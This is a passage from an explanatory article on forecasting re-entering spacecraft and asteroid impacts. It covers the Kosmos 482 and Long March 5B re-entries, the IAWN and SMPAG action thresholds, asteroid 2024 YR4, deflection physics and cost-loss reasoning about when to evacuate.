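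The Delft researchers think it most likely fell between 06:15 and 06:45, over south-west Asia or the Indian Ocean. Western media treated the Russian estimate, which placed the fall in the Indian Ocean west of Java, as final. But that estimate came without a margin of error, so nobody can judge how accurate it is.

Kosmos 482 was in some ways easy to forecast, because it was nearly round, so its orientation made little difference to the drag, and because the researchers could check their model against 53 years of tracking. They found that a mass of 480 kg fitted the record better than the usual 495 kg. A slightly larger area would have fitted equally well, because only the combination of mass, shape and area affects the orbit.

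From November 2024 their forecasts stayed close to 9 and 10 May, although the 20% rule would have allowed an error of over a month. The rule is a safety margin, and a forecast can be much more accurate when brief changes in the atmosphere average out over months. These changes have less time to average out in the last days before re-entry. Early in May, forecasts of solar activity proved wrong, and for a few days the Delft model predicted re-entry on 11 May.

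### The airspace closures of November 2022

China launched a module for its space station on 31 October 2022 and left the roughly 20-tonne main stage of the Long March 5B rocket to fall back uncontrolled. On 3 November the European Union's aviation safety agency published *Re-entry into Earth's Atmosphere of Space Debris of Rocket Long March 5B* (2022), which gave a re-entry window of 08:03 to 18:37 UTC the next day. EU SST prepared the forecast 26.5 hours before the middle of the window, and the margin of 5.3 hours either way was a fifth of that time.

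The stage would circle the Earth seven times in ten and a half hours, and some of its possible paths crossed southern Europe. EASA advised countries to consider restricting flights within 70 to 120 km on either side of the path.

The time of a possible impact was much less uncertain for any one country. Kaltenhaeuser, Freer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncontrolled Re-entry Risk for Aviation and the benefits of real time information*, note that forecasters can predict fairly accurately when an object will pass over a given place, even if they do not know where it will come down. A pass over 1,000 km of Spain takes just over two minutes. If the stage had been equally likely to fall at any moment in EASA's window, its chance of falling during one such pass would have been about 1 in 290. Updates overnight changed the odds, but Spain still faced an unlikely event whose possible time was well known,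 much as the whole Earth did with 2024 YR4.

Spain closed a strip extending 100 km on either side of the path, according to ENAIRE, its air traffic control operator. Elton (2022), in *Spain closes airspace and delays 300 flights as Chinese rocket debris plummets*, reports that the closure lasted 40 minutes, from 08:38 to 09:18 UTC, and delayed 300 of the 5,484 flights due that day at airports run by the Spanish operator Aena. The stage came down over the south-central Pacific at 10:01 UTC, according to US Space Command (SpaceNews, 2022), 43 minutes after Spain reopened its airspace and well inside EASA's window.

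The closure lasted much longer than the pass because debris takes time to reach the ground. When the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, most of the pieces fell within 40 minutes, but the lightest took up to two hours. This comes from *Airspace closures due to reentering space objects* (Wright, Boley and Byers, 2025), the main later study of such closures, which describes those of November 2022 as the first for an uncontrolled re-entry.

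France also closed part of its airspace, and the closures delayed 645 aircraft by an average of 29 minutes, or 312 hours in all. Some aircraft already in the air had to divert or turn back. Portugal, Italy and Greece were also under the path but kept their airspace open, and had to handle unexpected traffic from the closed areas. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that precautionary closures in general could cost airlines and passengers up to tens of millions of dollars.

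The short notice probably made the delays worse. Airlines know the planned time of a rocket launch in advance and can arrange their flights around it. According to Fortune (2025), a Falcon Heavy launch in Florida closed 1,000 miles of airspace for three hours in 2018. It delayed 563 flights, but only by about eight minutes each.

Wright and colleagues also estimated how often the problem will recur, using a decade of uncontrolled rocket re-entries and the positions of aircraft on 1 September 2023. Each year there is a 75% chance that a rocket stage will re-enter over airspace at least as busy as the part of southern Europe that closed in 2022. The chance is 26% for busier regions, such as the north-eastern United States, and 0.8% for the areas immediately around major airports.

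The chance of a stage hitting an aircraft is far smaller, about 1 in 430,000 a year. This probably understates the risk, because it assumes that each stage stays in one piece. An earlier estimate by The Aerospace Corporation, which included satellites and several fragments per object, was about 1 in 125,000 for 2021.

Kaltenhaeuser and colleagues propose acting in stages. Airlines would plan around the predicted passes in advance, controllers would clear a specific area only when tracking showed that it was at risk, and the airspace would reopen as soon as somebody confirmed the re-entry. Confirmation can be slow. On 10 May 2025, the evidence that Kosmos 482 had fallen was its failure to appear over Germany up to an hour and a half later. Objects also re-enter over countries with busy airspace. A Long March 4C stage came down over the upper Midwest of the United States on 24 January 2026,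 and *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for space operations, uses it as a test case.

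## Deciding when to act, deflect or evacuate

Spanish officials had less than a day to decide whether to close their airspace in November 2022. After an asteroid warning, governments may have years, but they too must decide how much to spend preparing for an impact that will probably not happen. In 2017 the two international groups that deal with asteroid threats agreed on when preparations should start.

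### The agreed thresholds

IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017), UN document A/AC.105/C.1/2017/CRP.25, contains three thresholds. Each action is due only when an object passes every limit in its row:

| Action | Impact probability | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | above 1% | above 10 metres | no limit |
| Preparations start on the ground | above 10% | above 20 metres | within 20 years |
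| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | above 1% | above 50 metres | within 50 years |

IAWN and SMPAG chose 10 metres for warnings because most objects larger than that can affect the ground, through a blast or falling pieces. They call the 1% threshold a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. The 20-metre limit is based on the Chelyabinsk explosion, in which an object about 18 metres across injured more than 1,500 people. The long horizon for missions allows time to send a spacecraft to study the asteroid first, and probably to leave a radio transponder there for precise tracking.

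Astronomers often know only how bright an asteroid is, so each size limit has an equivalent absolute magnitude, a brightness scale on which lower numbers are brighter. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* explains that the group was deliberately cautious in setting the limit for missions at magnitude 26, which corresponds to 50 metres only for a very dark asteroid that reflects 3% of sunlight. An asteroid that reflected 15% would be only about 22 metres across. 2024 YR4 had a magnitude of about 24, roughly six times as bright as the limit, so it met the brightness criterion even while its size was still estimated at 40 to 90 metres.

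The thresholds determine when to start planning, but not when to launch a spacecraft or move people. They also don't account for how far an object exceeds the minimum size. A 50-metre asteroid with a 1.1% chance of hitting the Earth triggers a warning and mission planning, but a 1 km asteroid with a 0.9% chance triggers neither, even though it would release about 8,000 times as much energy at the same speed. The thresholds are the same for an impact in three years as for one in 19 years, and they don't depend on when telescopes will next be able to observe the object.

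SMPAG's reason for the 10% limit is weak. It argues that preparing people requires a risk corridor, and that one becomes possible at an impact probability of 10%. But IAWN's notice described the corridor for 2024 YR4 when the probability was 1.3%, and a corridor normally stays long until an impact is almost certain. A country under the corridor would know little more about where the object would hit at 10% than at 1%.

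The higher limit does reduce false alarms, which matters because the chance of damage to any one town is much lower than the chance of an impact on the Earth. Suppose the possible impact points are spread evenly along a 23,000 km corridor and the blast causes damage up to 50 km away. Impacts along 100 km of the corridor would then damage a town on its centre line. At an impact probability of 10%, the town's chance of damage would be about 1 in 2,300. At 3.1%, the peak probability for 2024 YR4, it would be about 1 in 7,400.

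### Three dates

Whether to act now or wait depends on three dates:

- when the impact would happen,
- when new observations should settle whether it will,
- the last date on which each possible action would still work.

Evacuating a town takes days, so the deadline for deciding to do it comes shortly before the impact. The deadline for deciding to deflect the object comes much earlier, because a spacecraft takes years to build and fly. Waiting does little harm if the decisive observations will arrive before the deadline. Otherwise, governments have to decide using the probability they already have.

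Sometimes the first deadline is for an observation. Lance Benner told Borzych that the Goldstone radar could probably have detected 2024 YR4 if somebody had texted its operators by 28 December 2024, the day after the discovery. The three operators were away for the holidays. Farnocchia estimated that the Arecibo radar alone, if it had still existed, could have reduced the three-sigma uncertainty for 2032 to about 70,000 km by 2 January, a level the optical telescopes and JWST did not reach until June. Adding Goldstone would have reduced it to 15,000 km. IAWN has since tested automatic alerts to observers on another asteroid, 2025 FA22. In its November 2026 newsletter, ESA listed Goldstone's 70-metre antenna as under maintenance.

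### SMPAG's choice to wait

On 5 February 2025, when the impact probability was 1.6%, SMPAG decided it was premature to recommend specific missions. Borzych describes the thresholds as guidance rather than orders. Telescopes could still observe the asteroid for two or three months, and SMPAG planned to decide at the end of April or in early May, when the orbit would be known as precisely as ground-based telescopes allowed before 2028. Waiting would take about three months of the nearly eight years before the possible impact. According to ESA, SMPAG would have sent a recommendation to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs if the asteroid's estimated size had still been above 50 metres and its impact probability above 1%.

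According to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), IAWN similarly planned to send another notice if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to observe. It sent the all-clear within three weeks.

Waiting until the asteroid came back into view in June 2028 would have been much riskier. NASA approved the preliminary design of DART, the only spacecraft to have deflected an asteroid so far, in June 2017 and launched it in November 2021. A project that began in June 2028 and took as long would have been ready for launch in November 2032, a month before the possible impact. One that began in May 2025 would have been ready three years before the possible impact. The decision therefore had to come in spring 2025, whatever the probability was by then.

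Even that schedule may have been too slow for the best opportunities. A team led by Brent Barbee, who designs missions at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, found that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have reached the asteroid in February 2027, well before it passes the Earth in 2028. Barbee told Borzych that nobody can currently prepare such a mission that quickly.

ESA asked NASA on 6 February whether Lucy, a spacecraft already on its way to asteroids near Jupiter's orbit, could photograph 2024 YR4. The images might have improved the estimate of the asteroid's orbit tenfold, but taking them involved risk and expense, and telescopes on the ground could achieve the same improvement within about a month. NASA never formally asked the Lucy team.

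### The Moon case

After astronomers ruled out an Earth impact, there was still a 4% chance of a Moon impact, which the thresholds do not cover. IAWN has no mandate to monitor impacts on the Moon. Wiegert and colleagues calculated that such an impact could throw enough debris towards the Earth to raise the number of small particles hitting satellites to between 10 and 1,000 times the normal level. In a few days, satellites could be hit by as many particles as they would normally encounter in years. The severity would depend on where the asteroid hit, and they put the chance of an impact that sent a large share of its escaping debris to the Earth at about 1%. They suggested extending planetary defence to cover the Moon and the space around it.

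In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) found that the best launch dates for a mission to study the asteroid were in late 2028. Deflecting it appeared impractical, but a spacecraft could break it up, either by hitting it after a launch between April 2030 and April 2032 or by using a nuclear device launched between late 2029 and late 2031.

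Ground-based telescopes could not have confirmed or ruled out the impact before about June 2028, only months before the launch dates for a study mission. Agencies would have had to start building the spacecraft without knowing whether they needed it. The JWST observations of February 2026 removed this problem by ruling out the impact.

*Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) gave a more optimistic assessment of deflection. It found many launch windows and suggested that a spacecraft arriving at about 13.5 km per second could push the asteroid as DART had pushed its target. But its case rests mainly on whether a spacecraft could reach the asteroid. Whether the push would work depends on the asteroid's mass and how much time is left.

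### Making an asteroid early or late

The most efficient way to deflect an asteroid is usually to change its speed along its path, so that it reaches the crossing point before or after the Earth does. The change in speed alters the asteroid's orbital period, so the shift in its arrival time grows with every revolution.

For a nearly circular orbit, a small speed change Δv changes the semi-major axis a by

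Δa/a = 2 × Δv/v

where v is the asteroid's speed. By Kepler's third law, the period T changes by 1.5 times that percentage:

ΔT/T = 3 × Δv/v

After a time t, the asteroid is early or late by 3 × (Δv/v) × t. Multiplying by v gives the distance by which it has moved along its orbit:

s = 3 × Δv × t

A push of 1 cm per second ten years before the impact therefore moves the asteroid by

3 × 0.01 m/s × 316,000,000 s ≈ 9,500 km

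which is about one and a half times the Earth's radius. Without the Sun's gravity the same push would move it only a third as far. The direction of the effect is surprising, because an asteroid that speeds up enters a larger orbit and arrives late.

On a long elliptical orbit, the effect of a push depends on where it happens. 2024 YR4 moves at about 41.6 km per second at perihelion and 8.5 km per second at the far end of its orbit. A push of 1 cm per second along its path would change its period by about 7.4 minutes at perihelion but only 1.5 minutes at the far end. Two revolutions after a push at perihelion, the asteroid would be almost 15 minutes early or late, enough to miss a window of ten and a half minutes no matter when in that window it would have hit.

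In September 2022, DART hit Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact changed its speed by about 2.7 mm per second and shortened its orbit by around 33 minutes. By the formula, a push of that size would take about 25 years to move an asteroid by one Earth radius. ESA reported in December 2026 that its Hera spacecraft had found a crater across the full width of Dimorphos and one side flattened.

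A smaller asteroid is easier to push but also easier to break. At 60 metres across and a density of 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre, 2024 YR4 would have a mass of about 294,000 tonnes. A half-tonne spacecraft hitting it at 13.5 km per second would change its speed by

500 kg × 13,500 m/s / 294,000,000 kg = 2.3 cm per second

even without the extra push from rock thrown out of the crater. The escape speed at the asteroid's surface is only about 3.6 cm per second, so such a collision might shatter it. Its mass is also uncertain. JWST measured its diameter as 60 ± 7 metres, and at 67 metres it would have twice the mass it has at 53. These may be among the reasons why deflection looked impractical in the Moon case.

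A push that is too weak can move the impact to another country. If 2024 YR4 had been heading for the middle of its window, a three-minute delay would have moved the impact east along the corridor, towards India. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) lists the thresholds as completed and applied, but the criteria for aiming a deflection and the study of what happens if a deflection fails were still unfinished in October 2025.

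### Acting before a keyhole

Pushing an asteroid before it reaches a keyhole can be far easier than pushing it afterwards. If Apophis had been heading for the centre of its 616-metre keyhole for 2036, moving 308 metres by 2029 would have been enough to avoid the impact. After 2029, Apophis would have had to move by the Earth's enlarged radius, about 13,800 km. With seven years for each push to take effect, the speed changes are

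- before the keyhole: 308 m / (3 × 221,000,000 s) = 0.0005 mm per second,
- after the keyhole: 13,800,000 m / (3 × 221,000,000 s) = 21 mm per second.

The later push has to be about 45,000 times as strong, and the deadline for the cheap one is the 2029 encounter.

But astronomers would first have to know that the asteroid was heading for the keyhole. In mid-2005, the predicted position of Apophis in 2029 had a one-sigma uncertainty of about 3,200 km. A shift of a few hundred metres would have been as likely to move it into the keyhole as out of it, so a mission at that stage would have needed either a much stronger push or a transponder to measure the orbit more precisely first.

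### When to evacuate

Forecasters and economists use a simple rule to decide whether to protect against an uncertain event. If protection costs C and avoids a loss L when the event happens, its expected benefit is P × L. It is worth paying for when this exceeds the cost, which means when

P > C/L

Suppose that evacuating a town costs 20 million dollars and would avoid a loss of 400 million if an object hits. The town should evacuate if the probability of a hit is above 5%. The avoided loss includes the lives of residents but not the buildings, which an evacuation can't save.

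Different actions therefore have different probability thresholds. Flying glass caused most of the injuries at Chelyabinsk, and telling people to stay away from windows for an hour disrupts very little, so that warning is worth sending at a probability far too low to justify an evacuation.

The rule assumes that the choice is between acting now and never. In practice, officials can often wait for better data. In the following invented example, the same town has a 10% chance of being hit in a week, and observations three days from now will show for certain whether it will be. An evacuation today would work fully. One in three days' time would be rushed and cost 60 million. If f is the share of the avoidable loss that the late evacuation fails to prevent, the expected cost of waiting is

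P × (C_late + f × L)

since the town pays only if the impact turns out to be coming. The results are:

| Plan | Expected cost, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Evacuate today | 20 |
| Wait, if a late evacuation prevents the whole loss | 0.1 × 60 = 6 |
| Wait, if it prevents only 40% of the loss | 0.1 × (60 + 240) = 30 |
| Spend 2 million on buses and routes today, then wait, if this raises the share to 90% | 2 + 0.1 × (60 + 40) = 12 |

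Under the simple rule, evacuating today is justified because the 10% impact probability is above the 5% threshold. But waiting is better if a late evacuation would prevent at least 65% of the loss. If a late evacuation would prevent all of the loss, evacuating today is better only when the impact probability is above 33%. If a late evacuation would come too late for most people, the threshold falls back towards 5%.

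Cheap preparation can be the best choice because it makes waiting safer. Planning a space mission is meant to do the same. In an exercise with a fictional asteroid, *Planetary Defense Conference Exercise 2017* (2017) recommends studying possible missions at an impact probability of 1%, but not starting real preparations for one.

### A known minute and an open-ended threat

People have to stay away for as long as the danger could arrive, so the cost of an evacuation grows with the width of the time window. In another invented example, 100,000 people leave a day before the earliest possible time and return a day after the latest. Each day away costs 100 dollars a person, and the evacuation would avoid a loss of one billion dollars:

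| Possible times | Days away | Cost, millions of dollars | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known minute | 2 | 20 | 2% |
| Any time in one week | 9 | 90 | 9% |
| Any time in three months | 92 | 920 | 92% |

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began throwing out steam and ash in July 1976. Volcanologists argued in public over whether molten rock was rising towards the surface. On 15 August the authorities ordered about 70,000 people to leave, and most stayed away for more than three months. The steam explosions continued, but no large eruption followed.

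Moving 70,000 people from around La Soufrière for three months meant more than 6 million days away from home, compared with 140,000 for a two-day evacuation. The outcome alone doesn't show that the decision was wrong. In 1902 an eruption of Mont Pelée on nearby Martinique killed about 28,000 people, and with so many lives at stake, even a modest probability of a similar eruption could justify leaving. But nobody could give a date after which La Soufrière would be safe, so the authorities had no obvious moment to send people home, whereas an asteroid that misses stops being a danger at a known minute.

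For an asteroid, it is harder to predict where it will hit than when. In January 2025, governments could not have known whether to evacuate Bogotá, Lagos or Mumbai. When a rocket stage is falling, airspace managers can limit this problem by closing each strip of airspace only while the stage might pass over it, as Spain did for 40 minutes.

### One chance in four

On 13 January 2004 LINEAR, an asteroid survey in New Mexico, reported four positions of a faint object that received the temporary label AL00667. According to the Minor Planet Center's automatic prediction, it would be about 40 times brighter by the next day, which meant that it would be extremely close to the Earth. Steven Chesley of JPL calculated that it had about a one-in-four chance of hitting the Earth within a day or two, somewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. It appeared to be about 30 metres across. That night, some of the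 astronomers involved discussed whether to alert the authorities.

Clouds prevented many observers from checking. Brian Warner, an amateur astronomer in Colorado, had a clear sky and photographed the area where the object would be if it was about to hit, but found nothing there. Later observations showed that the object, which astronomers named 2004 AS1, was about 500 metres across and would pass some 12 million km away.

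With a 25% impact probability and a size of 30 metres, AL00667 would easily have passed IAWN's present threshold for a warning. It would also have passed the threshold for preparations on the ground, but these are hardly possible for half the planet in one day. Waiting a few hours for a single photograph was sensible, because it could show whether the object would hit, and an evacuation was impossible without a location. If clouds had also covered Colorado, the choice would have been harder, because a warning could still have helped people to avoid windows but had a 75% chance of being a false alarm. Systems now check new objects within minutes and alert observers first, so the decisive photograph can be taken sooner.

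### The 2025 exercise

Space agencies practised these decisions on the fictional asteroid 2024 PDC25 for the Planetary Defense Conference of May 2025. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the group received a mock notice from IAWN on 1 August 2024 and then met weekly. The group divided the work into six packages, covering missions to study and to deflect the asteroid, the spacecraft for each, the costs and communication. The real notice about 2024 YR4 interrupted the exercise.

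*NASA Analysis of Space Mission Options for the 2025 Planetary Defense Conference* compares three ways of changing the asteroid's path: hitting it with a spacecraft, pushing it slowly with the exhaust (an ion beam) of a spacecraft flying alongside, and setting off a nuclear device. It also covers how large a speed change an asteroid can tolerate before it starts to break apart.

In the scenario, a flyby confirmed the impact 13 years ahead, early enough for a push of 1 cm per second to move the asteroid about 12,300 km, nearly the Earth's diameter. The same push five years later would have moved it only 7,600 km. Launching a study mission while the impact was still unlikely therefore left time for a gentler deflection. SMPAG also concluded that its legal experts should take part in such exercises from the beginning. SMPAG will join the next exercise, for the conference in Montreal in May 2027.

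In an earlier exercise, described in *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019), space agencies sent six spacecraft to hit a fictional asteroid. Three succeeded but accidentally broke off a fragment that was still heading for the Earth. No nuclear device was available to deal with it, because governments had taken too long to settle the controversy over using one.

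### Objections to fixed thresholds

A single limit treats very different cases alike, whereas the cost-loss rule would set a lower probability for a larger asteroid or a shorter deadline. When SMPAG began work on its criteria, it allowed for graduated thresholds, with different actions at different levels. In its final report, it preferred limits that are "simple and easy to understand". This is reasonable because nearly 200 governments have to interpret the message, and SMPAG can still meet earlier about a very large asteroid.

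Better telescopes may make impact warnings too frequent. IAWN and SMPAG justified the 1% limit partly by noting that such probabilities are rare. But if about one in 100 objects that reach 1% goes on to hit, and objects of at least 10 metres hit every 10 to 40 years, surveys that found all of them early enough could produce between two and ten warnings a year. Almost all would be false alarms, and people might stop paying attention. The experts Borzych interviewed already expect more objects at Torino level 1, and their estimates range from several a year to one a month. IAWN could raise the minimum size for formal warnings, or send warnings about smaller objects only to the countries under the risk corridor.

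A warning can also be too precise about where an asteroid would hit. SMPAG's report includes a sample warning about an invented asteroid with a 4% chance of hitting near the coast of southern California at 13:13 UTC on the nonexistent date of 31 September 2028. Giving the time to the minute is realistic, but naming one stretch of coast is not, because at 4% the corridor of possible impact points would still be very long. A government that copied the sample might prepare Los Angeles and fail to warn the other cities under the corridor.

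Agreed thresholds are useful even when agencies are free to ignore them. When an asteroid passed SMPAG's limit for mission planning in January 2025, SMPAG chose not to start planning. But because of the limit, it met within two days of IAWN's notice, published its reasons and set a date for a decision. Without an agreed number, the agencies would first have had to argue about whether a 1.3% chance of impact was worth a meeting. In the United States, NASA has used a separate set of national benchmarks for space missions in its exercises, so the two official lists could call for different responses to the same asteroid.
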